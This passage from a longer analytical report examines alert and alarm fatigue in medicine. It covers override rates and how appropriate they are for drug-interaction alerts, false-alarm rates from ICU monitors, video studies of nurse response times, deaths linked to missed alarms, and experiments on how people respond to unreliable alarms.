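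The pharmacists also found dangerous errors in 88 of the 8,159 blood-thinner overrides they reviewed. In these cases, the doctor had given the usual explanation that the treatments did not overlap, but the patient was on two of the drugs at once. Doctors corrected all 88 after hearing from a pharmacist. Van De Sijpe and colleagues think these errors strongly indicate alert fatigue. Fatigue is a plausible cause, since a doctor who types the same true sentence dozens of times might type it once when it is false. But the doctors' explanation was right about 99% of the time, and the researchers have no figure for how often doctors would make this mistake if they rarely saw the alert.

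Multiplying the override rate by the share of overrides that were mistaken gives the number of mistakes per 100 alerts. This is about 3 at Leuven (88.2% × 3.2%) and about 19 in the Boston practices (60.2% × 31.8%), if the heaviest overriders were typical. Leuven may have had far fewer mistakes per alert despite its much higher override rate.

The two standards differ, which weakens the comparison. The Boston panel judged pairs of drugs against the literature, while the Leuven pharmacists decided whether a case was worth a message to the doctor. A pharmacist may let a minor risk pass that a research panel would call an error. The pharmacists reviewed about 23 overrides each working day, in a half-time post that also covered other checks. Nearly all the overrides were harmless, so the pharmacists may have missed some dangerous ones for the same reason that doctors do. A doctor may also have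 stopped one of the drugs before the pharmacist looked, and that counts as an appropriate override even if the original decision was wrong.

### Why the share of appropriate overrides varies so much

Some results from other hospitals fall between these two, and others fall well below them. Poly and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the studies they reviewed. For interaction alerts alone, the range is 0% to 95% in their abstract but 0% to 84% in their discussion. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

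Some of this spread comes from differences between types of alert. The table shows results for six types from a study of outpatients by Nanji and others, as Poly and colleagues report them. "Preferred drug" alerts ask the doctor to switch to a drug on an approved list. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate, which assumes that the reviewed overrides were typical.

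| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Mistaken overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Preferred drug | 85% | 57% | 37 |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers judged more than ten times as many of the kidney overrides to be mistakes. Allergy alerts are often wrong. The patient may have since taken the drug safely, or the alert may be for a drug that is only chemically related to the one that caused the reaction. Kidney alerts typically recommend a lower dose because the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly, which reviewers can check against a laboratory result.

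The low figure for interaction alerts is harder to explain, because Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of such overrides appropriate. Both studies cover the same three years, share five researchers and report the same override rate of 60.2%, so they very probably drew on the same alerts. Poly and colleagues' tables do contain errors. For example, they give Slight's override rate as 53.4%, which is actually the share of sampled overrides that came from the ten most common pairs of drug classes. But Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), also describe interaction alerts as having the highest rate of inappropriate overrides in the outpatient study. If the 12% is right, two groups of reviewers with overlapping members judged the same alerts very differently. Counting overrides as appropriate only when doctors did what they promised would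 explain only part of the gap, since it lowers Slight's figure to 43%.

Reviewers usually write their criteria in advance, using guidelines and earlier studies, and then compare each override and the doctor's stated reason with the patient's chart. Some may accept a reason such as "patient has already tolerated the combination", while others look for proof. Slight and colleagues accepted this reason only if enough time had passed for the newer drug to build up in the body, which was true in 63 of 78 cases. Reviewers also differ on whether to judge the pair of drugs or the individual patient, and on how much risk makes a decision wrong.

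The share of overrides judged appropriate depends as much on which overrides a study reviews as on its criteria. The 0% figure for interaction alerts comes from a study of cases in which intensive-care doctors had dismissed the alert as an "inaccurate warning", so it applies only to overrides made for that reason. Doctors will look good if their system produces many useless alerts, because overriding a useless alert is almost always appropriate.

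Two reviewers in the same study usually agree. Poly and colleagues report values of 0.79 to 0.97 for kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. High agreement shows only that the reviewers applied the same criteria consistently, and a team using other criteria could agree as closely on a different answer. Reviewers of the Seoul emergency-department alerts agreed less. They had to judge whether each alert mattered to the patient, which is harder than checking a chart for a blood test.

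### Harm after an override

Few studies also measure whether patients were harmed. Only five of the 44 in the preprint by O'Sullivan and colleagues assessed clinical outcomes.

The most detailed results come from a study by Wong and others of intensive-care patients in 2016 and 2017. According to Poly and colleagues, the study's reviewers counted 16.5 definite or potential adverse drug events (harm caused by a drug) per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. For interaction alerts, the figures were 11.4 and 2.0. In a statistical model, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71), and patients stayed in intensive care about two days longer.

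The size of the difference suggests that the reviewers' judgments are informative, but it does not show that the overrides caused the harm. Very sick patients receive more drugs, need riskier combinations and suffer more complications regardless of how their doctors respond to alerts. Reviewers who can see in the chart that a patient deteriorated may also be more inclined to judge the earlier decision a mistake. The count includes potential events, so the rate of confirmed harm must be lower than 16.5 per 100.

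Appropriate overrides also carry some risk, because doctors sometimes have to give a risky drug when the alternatives are worse. According to a summary of the study by CRICO, a malpractice insurer for Harvard-affiliated hospitals, doctors were right in about four out of five overrides. At the rates above, 100 overrides would then include 80 appropriate ones, followed by about 2.2 events, and 20 inappropriate ones, followed by about 3.3. About 40% of the events would therefore follow overrides that reviewers judged appropriate.

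Other intensive-care studies also found that adverse drug events were more common after inappropriate overrides, but they found fewer events. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) examined alerts about doses above the usual maximum. Reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate, and Poly and colleagues give the event rates as 1.3 per 100 appropriate overrides and 5.0 per 100 inappropriate ones. An earlier study covered more than 47,000 overridden alerts of several types. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a US government summary of that study, reports that most of the overrides were appropriate and that the researchers identified seven adverse drug events, which were more likely after an inappropriate override.

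In the comparison of commercial and older software, reviewers found no adverse drug events after 43 overrides of interaction alerts for drugs that doctors should not combine. This is weak evidence of safety, because if the true rate of harm were 5%, a sample of 43 would still contain no cases about one time in nine. Even a dangerous combination usually does a given patient no visible harm, so studies need thousands of overrides to measure the harm well, and reviewers have to read the charts one at a time.

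### Whether drug alerts improve patients' health

Override studies look only at alerts that have already appeared, so they lack the comparison group needed to find out whether alerts help patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, searched for controlled studies of interaction alerts published from 1990 through 2024. They found seven randomised trials and one cohort study, with 43,413 patients in total.

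Alerts changed what doctors prescribed (odds ratio 2.08), though the confidence interval of 1.01 to 4.27 means the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to very large. Alerts did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). Deaths were rare, at 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, and the difference was not statistically significant. In one study, patients in the alert group left hospital three hours sooner, a difference Holbrook and colleagues call minor and possibly irrelevant.

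These results do not rule out a real benefit. The interval for harmful interactions is compatible with alerts cutting the odds by 44% or raising them by 34%, and alerts may prevent some harm that the trials were too small to detect. But the trials do not justify confidence that alerts work, and Holbrook and colleagues note that alerts also take up doctors' time and can themselves do harm.

Another 2025 review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, has a much more favourable main finding. It covers 69 studies of alerts at the point of prescribing, 58 of which (84%) reported better prescribing. Eleven studies looked at patient outcomes, and seven reported a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. The reviewers conclude that hospitals should continue to invest in these systems.

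The two reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they address different questions. The 69 studies cover many types of alert, and interaction alerts did relatively poorly. They improved prescribing in five of the ten studies where the reviewers could isolate their effect, compared with six of seven studies for dose-range alerts and nine of eleven for alerts that use laboratory results. This may be because a laboratory alert can use the patient's own test results, whereas a basic interaction alert may use only the fact that two drugs are on the same list. The reviewers do not test this explanation.

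The positive review also includes weaker evidence. Only 13 of its 69 studies were randomised trials, and eight of those found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the other 56. These other studies compared prescribing before and after a hospital switched on an alert, or followed it over time. Only 12 of them allowed for seasonal changes, and prescribing can also improve for other reasons, such as a training campaign in the same month. The reviewers counted how many studies found an improvement, regardless of its size. They also warn that researchers may be more likely to publish positive results.

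In one randomised trial that the review counts as beneficial for prescribing, the alert was almost a hard stop. Researchers ended the trial early because the alert delayed treatment for four patients. Changes in prescribing are therefore a poor substitute for measuring patients' health. Together, the two reviews give good reason to think that well-targeted alerts change prescribing and weaker reason to think that some types help patients. They give no clear evidence either way on whether interaction alerts help patients.

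### What an override rate can measure

An override rate measures how often an alert fails to stop an order, and it gives a rough idea of how much work overriding takes. Doctors at Leuven typed a reason and a password 33,888 times in two years to get past very severe alerts. A high rate for one alert is a good reason to review that alert. The rate also sets an upper limit on wrong overrides, but it cannot show whether the alerts or the doctors are at fault.

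The override rate is also a poor measure of how much doctors value an alert. Van De Sijpe and colleagues surveyed doctors at Leuven, and 88% of the 173 whose answers they analysed rated the interaction alerts as moderately to very useful, although doctors there overrode nearly nine in ten of the most serious ones. About half had changed a prescription because of an alert in the previous three months. The blood-thinner warning was named among the least useful alerts by 56 doctors and among the most useful by 53. Both answers make sense, because the warning is usually wrong but sometimes catches a patient who really is on two blood thinners. Only about one in ten of the hospital's doctors answered the survey, and those with a favourable view may have been more likely to reply.

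Researchers have often used the override rate as a stand-in for alert fatigue because they lacked a better measure. For their 2026 review, Ray and colleagues planned to collect definitions of alert fatigue from existing systematic reviews, which they expected to contain clear criteria for deciding whether it was present. Only one of the 22 reviews did, and it measured the number of alerts doctors received, not how they responded. Ray and colleagues then widened their search to anything the reviews measured about alerts. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

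Ray and colleagues also argue that comparing overrides across alert types helps show whether fatigue is the cause. If doctors were tired of alerts, they should override all types at similar rates, and the most relevant type would then have the most inappropriate overrides. In the outpatient study in the table, interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Ray and colleagues think doctors may have underestimated the danger of interactions in particular, or the alerts may have explained it badly. If so, hospitals would do better to make the severity clearer than to show fewer alerts, and removing alerts could let real dangers through. The argument is useful but not decisive, because a tired doctor could still find some types of alert easier to dismiss than others.

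Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. This would distinguish doctors who override useless alerts from those who have stopped noticing important ones. They describe the proposal as hypothetical, and nobody has yet validated it. Hospitals would need a baseline from before the fatigue set in, but many switched on their alerts years ago, and a new doctor may already be fatigued by alerts at a previous hospital. Reviewers would also have to judge appropriateness repeatedly by the same standard, and different teams have so far judged it very differently.

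Newton (2026), a study based on clinicians' own accounts, found that alert fatigue comes in degrees and depends on a person's mood and experience, the type of shift and the expectations of the workplace. A single yes-or-no test may therefore not suit it either. Newton recommends that researchers also ask clinicians how they feel about alerts, which can reveal weariness that Ray's measure would miss.

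Long records of override rates already exist, but they don't show how often the overrides were right. Topaz and others followed drug-allergy alerts from 2004 to 2013 and found that overrides became more common. Poly and colleagues list no figure for how many of those overrides were appropriate. Without that figure, the increase could mean that doctors paid less attention over the decade, or that the software showed them more alerts that deserved to be overridden.

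## Bedside monitor alarms and the time nurses take to respond

Researchers rarely have a baseline from before fatigue set in when they study drug alerts, but they can get close to one when they study bedside alarms. Monitors log when each alarm starts and cameras show when a nurse arrives, so researchers can compare response times after two quiet hours with those after two noisy hours. One team did this twice at a children's hospital in Philadelphia and got conflicting results.

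### How a monitor decides to sound

A physiological monitor displays a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and raises three kinds of alarm. Parameter alarms sound when a measurement stays above or below a limit for a few seconds. Arrhythmia alarms sound when software detects an abnormal rhythm in the electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical trace of the heartbeat. Technical alarms sound when the monitor has no usable signal, for example because an electrode has come off.

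Bedside monitor alarms can go off for a patient in no danger, as Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) show in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, using recordings from the University of California, San Francisco. Electrodes pick up movement as well as the heartbeat. In one recording, six of the seven ECG leads (views of the heart from different electrodes) showed a dangerous-looking rhythm while the seventh showed a normal one, probably because the patient was doing something like brushing teeth. The bedside screen usually displayed only two leads, both of which showed the dangerous-looking rhythm, so a nurse who looked only at the screen would have seen what looked like an emergency.

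The software can also miss real heartbeats. A US standard calls for monitors to ignore electrical spikes smaller than 0.15 millivolts, but manufacturers use higher cutoffs, such as 0.5 millivolts. If a patient's heart produces small spikes, the monitor may signal that the heart has stopped while it is beating steadily.

Hospitals set alarm limits for a whole unit, so the limits do not suit every patient. At UCSF the heart-rate alarm sounded above 130 beats a minute unless a nurse changed the limit. One patient with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, had an average heart rate of 130 to 135. The patient set off the heart-rate alarm 15,433 times and the atrial-fibrillation alarm 15,296 times, or about 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and switched the other alarm to a silent message, but nobody did. Nurses in some hospitals cannot make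 such changes alone, and at the Philadelphia hospital they needed a physician's order. Manufacturers also prefer sensitive settings and, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, deliberately choose a low specificity, which means a high false-alarm rate.

### Alarm counts in intensive care

Drew and colleagues stored every alarm from the 77 beds in UCSF's five adult intensive care units during March 2013, when the units treated 461 patients. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms: 1,154,201 for arrhythmias, 791,632 for technical problems and 612,927 for measurements outside their limits. Most were silent text messages. The 381,560 audible alarms came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. This rate is consistent with counting only occupied beds, which averaged 65.9 per day.

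Four nurse scientists then checked all 12,671 alarms of six arrhythmia types that the hospital had set to be audible. They compared the seven ECG leads with each other and, where necessary, with the patient's blood pressure and oxygen traces. Two of them separately judged a sample of 300 alarms and agreed on 95%. The four found that 11,251 of the 12,671 alarms (88.8%) were false.

| What the alarm reported | Alarms | False |
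|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers without pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat for 5 to 6 seconds) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a run of fast beats from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (no heartbeat for 3 seconds) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (like tachycardia, but slower) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (very slow beats from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

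The 88.8% false alarm rate is based on 12,671 alarms, which were about 3% of the audible alarms and included none for oxygen or blood pressure. It therefore does not describe monitor alarms in general. One patient with small ECG spikes produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the rest would still be false.

Only about 9% of the false alarms occurred when the ECG was too noisy to read. In more than nine out of ten false alarms for asystole or a pause, the researchers could see a heartbeat in at least one lead. Software that used all seven leads could have caught most of these errors without raising the alarm threshold.

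Many of the true alarms called for no action either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms. Treatment guidelines recommend acting only when an episode causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds, and just 12 lasted that long. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. Ignoring every ventricular tachycardia alarm that month would have been right nearly every time but would have missed these 12 episodes. Drew and colleagues therefore reject a 30-second delay before the alarm sounds.

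Other hospitals have reported that from under 1% to 36% of alarms were actionable, meaning that they deserved attention or treatment. In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues found that the share was highest on adult wards (20% to 36%) and low in children's intensive care (3% to 13%). Only four of the 24 observational studies in their review met their standard for a low risk of bias.

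Recent counts vary just as much. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 oxygen sensor alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. *From perception to response*, a 2026 review of wearable monitors, describes a ward system that sent an alert only after a reading had been abnormal for at least 14 minutes. Patients there had a median of 4.5 alerts a day. Of the 972 alerts, 878 were technical. Reviewers judged 33 of the other 94 true and 41 false, and could not decide on 20. Differences in how sick the patients were account for some of the gap between 4.5 alerts a day and 187, but the delay must account for much of it.

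### Timing nurses on video

A monitor's log records when an alarm ended but often not why. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, staff silenced a third of the lower-priority oxygen alarms, and the other two thirds ended without being silenced. The researchers could not tell from the log whether a nurse had repositioned the baby or the baby had recovered unaided.

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. They mounted up to six cameras in a child's room to cover the monitor, the patient and every door and window. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. By this definition,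 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

The researchers then analysed 647 alarms of types that can signal a threat to life, all of which sounded when no clinician was in the room. For each alarm, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a door or window, and counted the useless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives response times in minutes, both as the observed median and as estimated by a statistical model.

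| Useless alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, observed | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, observed | Ward, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

In intensive care, nurses took longer to respond with each step up in the number of preceding useless alarms. On the ward, the observed median response time did not rise steadily, but the slowest responses took longer. Nurses there responded to 90% of alarms within 25 minutes after few useless alarms, and within 64 minutes after 80 or more. The groups with the most useless alarms were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and their modelled response times did not differ significantly from those of the middle groups.

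This is better evidence of fatigue than an override rate because it compares responses at different levels of exposure. Almost all the alarms were useless at every level, yet nurses responded more slowly as alarms accumulated. The main test also compared responses within each nurse, so a few habitually slow nurses cannot explain the trend. Four of the 36 nurses said they responded faster because of the cameras, which would be more likely to hide a slowdown than to create one.

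Even so, fatigue is only one possible cause of the slower responses. A very sick or restless child may set off more alarms and also make more work for the nurse, and the study was too small to adjust for workload. The nurse's knowledge of the patient is even harder to separate from fatigue, because the researchers counted alarms from the same child. A nurse who had checked on a wriggling baby five times may have learned that the baby's movement was setting off the monitor, so responding more slowly to the sixth alarm could be good judgment. Slow responses could also lead to more alarms, since a loose sensor can keep setting off alarms until the nurse fixes it.

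An earlier study by Voepel-Lewis and others, of adults after orthopaedic surgery, gives mixed support to the fatigue explanation. Paine and colleagues report that nurses in that study took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest. But response time was not associated with the number of false alarms, which is the association the fatigue explanation would most clearly predict.

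### The larger study

Bonafide's team went back to the ward and filmed for more than twice as long, which gave them enough data to adjust for other influences. The new study, published in 2017, covered 551 hours, 100 children and 38 nurses. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives the main results. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or about 0.4%. The median response time after adjustment was 10.4 minutes, and it depended heavily on circumstances:

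| Faster response | Minutes | Slower response | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 | Nurse caring for more than two | 10.6 |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse with a year or more | 8.8 |
| Child under the complex care service | 5.3 | Other children | 11.1 |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 | Earlier alarms had not | 10.7 |
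| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |

The number of useless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. The 2015 ward result may therefore have come from staffing or some other factor that the first study could not adjust for. The new study did not include intensive care, where the earlier trend was clearer, so the intensive care result still lacks a proper test.

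Alarm fatigue over a longer period could still slow responses. Experienced nurses were slower, perhaps because of years of useless alarms, or perhaps because they judge better which alarms can wait. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that responses also slowed a little with each hour of a shift, which ordinary tiredness would explain.

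The researchers suggest that nurses quickly estimate how likely an alarm is to be an emergency. This amounts to estimating the alarm's positive predictive value for that patient, using information the monitor lacks, such as whether a parent is sitting by the bed. The hospital reports in its summary that nurses responded to the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and interprets this as a sign that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms mattered.

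That result is encouraging, but it comes from only 50 alarms, and some responses may have been much slower than the average. The definition of an actionable alarm may also make the nurses' responses look faster than they were. If the team used the 2015 definition, an alarm counted as actionable when a nurse arrived and treated the child. If a nurse came late and the child had already recovered, the alarm would count only if reviewers decided that somebody should have stepped in.

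Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms in pediatric unit* describes a study in which observers followed nine nurses on a children's ward for 61 hours. The nurses decided not to respond to 67% of alarms, most often because of a "reassuring clinical context", such as a medical team already in the room. The original paper, *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit*, also lists short alarm duration as a common reason. As with drug alerts, many of these decisions were probably right.

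### Emergency departments

Emergency staff respond much faster to severe alarms than to milder ones. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months, about 340,000 of them technical. The median time staff took to confirm an alarm by pressing a control on the monitor was 11 seconds for the most severe alarms and 132 seconds for the next level down.

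Nurses took longer to confirm alarms when there were more of them, and the delay grew much faster for milder alarms than for severe ones. Confirming a severe alarm took one second longer for every 128 additional alarms an hour, while confirming a milder one took one second longer for every 4.8. Technical alarms alone ranged from about 100 an hour before dawn to 350 in the afternoon. An increase of 250 alarms an hour would correspond to about 2 extra seconds for a severe alarm and 52 for a milder one.

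If these delays reflect fatigue, it has had little effect on responses to the most important alarms. Response time is a limited measure, however, because milder alarms stop sounding on their own when the patient's readings return to normal but still need confirming, so some of the delay is for a task that can safely wait. The researchers also could not tell true alarms from false ones.

Busy hours bring more alarms and leave staff less time to answer them. A second Swedish study, *Correlations between monitor alarm workload and overall workload in Swedish emergency departments* (2026), found a moderate correlation of 0.53 between alarm workload and overall workload in 184 staff surveys. Any study that finds slower responses in noisy hours, without adjusting for how busy the staff were, may be measuring the effect of workload as much as the effect of alarms.

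### Deaths linked to missed alarms

Some patients have died after staff did not respond to alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 death at a well-known medical centre. Several low heart-rate alarms sounded before the patient's cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, describes another case from that year in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). A 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury from a falling branch. Alarms sounded when his heart rate rose and his oxygen level fell, but staff did not come until an hour later, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He had suffered irreversible brain damage and died days later.

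The Commission's database held 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012. Eighty ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. Staff had wrongly turned off alarms in 36 events. The alarm system was missing or inadequate in 30, the alarm could not be heard everywhere it was needed in 25, and the settings were improper in 21. An event could have several causes. Fatigue may have led staff to turn off alarms, but it would not make an alarm inaudible. The Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it, so its figures do not show how many of the 80 deaths involved fatigue.

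The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a larger count, with 566 alarm-related deaths in its database of device incidents. Sources disagree on the period these deaths cover. The Joint Commission's alert gives January 2005 to June 2010, which would be about 103 deaths a year. The accompanying press release (Joint Commission, 2013) refers to more than 560 deaths in "a recent four-year period", and Beresford (2013), writing in a magazine for hospital doctors, gives 2005 to 2008. Over four years, the rate would be about 142 a year.

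Both databases miss many cases. Reporting to the Commission is mostly voluntary, and the Commission warns against using its data to infer how common such events are or whether they are increasing. Industry experts also consider the FDA's number too low. A death may never enter either database if nobody connects it with an alarm. But the counts also include ventilators, infusion pumps and other devices, so the number of deaths from missed monitor alarms could still be lower than the counts.

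In June 2013 the Joint Commission made alarm management a National Patient Safety Goal for 2014 (ECRI, *Alarm Management as a Patient Safety Goal*, 2013). Hospitals had to treat alarm safety as a priority and identify their most important alarms, and by 2016 they had to have policies for managing them. Paine and colleagues note that the case for making alarms a national priority rested largely on anecdotes, incident reports and small studies that nobody had reviewed systematically.

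## How repeated false alarms change the way people respond

The two Philadelphia studies had conflicting results on whether useless alarms slow a nurse's response to the next one. The question is hard to settle partly because "alarm fatigue" may have several causes. Nurses may arrive late because they distrust the monitor, no longer notice it or are busy with another patient, and each cause would need a different remedy.

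### Four explanations

The best-known explanation is learned distrust, or the "cry wolf" effect. In the 1970s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested how the cancellation of one threat changes people's fear of a second, similar threat, and his 1984 book on false alarms took its title from the fable. If each false alarm makes the alarm system less credible, as this account holds, then explaining why it happened should limit the damage. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing on public warnings, writes that people usually respond to the next warning as readily as before if they understand why a single false alarm happened. Repeated false alarms do more harm, and over time people take fewer precautions against hazards with a high proportion of false alarms.

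Probability matching is the theory that people respond to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be real. If they expect three quarters of alarms to be real, they respond to about three quarters of all alarms.

Habituation is a weakening response to any repeated signal, whether or not the signal is true. Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over five working days as they viewed computer security warnings. Attention to the warnings declined, recovered partly between days, and declined less if the warnings' appearance kept changing. In a three-week field experiment, phone users also heeded app-permission warnings less over time, and the decline was again smaller when the appearance varied. Distrust alone cannot explain the smaller decline, because a new colour or layout does not make a warning more accurate.

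The last explanation is overload, in which people get more alarms than they have the time and attention to handle. They may trust every alarm and still leave some unanswered.

| Explanation | What weakens the response | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | A high share of false alarms | Fewer false alarms, or a good explanation of them |
| Probability matching | A high share of false alarms | A higher share of real alarms |
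| Habituation | Repetition, even of real alarms | A break, or a new appearance |
| Overload | Too many demands at once | Fewer alarms, or more time |

### Matching the response to the alarm's reliability

In laboratory experiments, researchers can set the share of alarms that are real and measure how people respond. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and others, people mostly responded at once when at least 39% of the alarms were real, but were clearly slower when only 25% were. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 students work on a demanding task while alarms sounded. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, and the other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss's 1993 dissertation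 on the same experiment, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the task also changed how often students responded, but only modestly.

Matching is a poor strategy if the person has no way to tell one alarm from another. If C is again the cost of responding, L the loss from a miss and p the chance that an alarm is real, a person who responds to a share q of the alarms, picked blindly, pays on average

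q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

per alarm. This is a straight line in q, so the lowest cost is always at one end, where the person answers every alarm or none. Suppose a quarter of the alarms are real and a miss costs ten times as much as a response. Answering every alarm costs C per alarm, ignoring them all costs 2.5C, and matching costs about 2.1C.

People match probabilities even when money is at stake. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that many people who matched rated the all-or-none strategy as better after reading a description of it. People who matched also scored lower on a test of whether people question their intuitive answers. Matching therefore looks more like a first impulse than a considered strategy.

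Later evidence suggests that fewer people match their response rate to an alarm's reliability than the early experiments implied. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered supplies and decided whether to rework each container of product, while an alarm system judged its quality. Everyone had the same detector, but the researchers varied how often containers were faulty, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real. Students practised with feedback, then learned the system's true error rates, but they could not check individual alarms.

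In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were real, the average response rate was close to what matching predicts, but individuals differed widely. Of the 35 students in these groups, 16 ignored at least nine in ten alarms, three answered nearly all of them, and 16 fell in between. Those in between generally answered more alarms than matching predicts, such as 66% when half were real. An average response rate that tracks reliability is therefore weak evidence that individuals match.

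The 16 students who ignored nearly every alarm were following the incentives. The experiment awarded two points for a correct decision and deducted two for a wrong one, whether the student missed a real alarm or responded to a false one. Ignoring the alarms was therefore the best policy whenever fewer than half were real, and it left more time for ordering supplies. In a real plant, the same policy could be disastrous because a missed alarm can do far more harm than an unnecessary check.

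### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

People also get information from an alarm system when it is quiet, and its errors can change how they treat that silence. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish compliance, the tendency to do what an alert calls for, from reliance, the tendency not to act while no alert sounds. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make an alarm less informative, and misses should reduce only reliance, because they make silence less informative. For example, if a tank alarm often sounds falsely but never misses a high level, the operator has good reason to doubt it when it sounds but no reason to worry when it is quiet.

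In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether compliance (responding to an alert) is independent of reliance (trusting that silence means no failure). They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick and press a key whenever a deliberately hard-to-read gauge left a safe range, which changed on every trial. One group had no help. The others had an aid that announced failures with a spoken alert, and were told what kind of errors to expect. Over 80 trials, half of them with a failure, one aid made no errors, one made only false alarms (32), and one made only misses (32). Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials.

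| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in detecting failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Response time, failures the aid announced (seconds) | none announced | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

Misses did not affect compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, students answered as fast as those with the perfect aid. False alarms greatly reduced compliance, but mostly by slowing people down. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still answered 93% of the real alarms, but took about four times as long as students with the perfect aid, probably because they read the gauge first. Even so, they complied with 35% of the false alarms.

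False alarms also seem to have reduced reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured students' steering error in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. It averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, 182 with the miss-prone aid, and about 130 or less with a perfect aid or no aid. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but they apparently kept looking at it.

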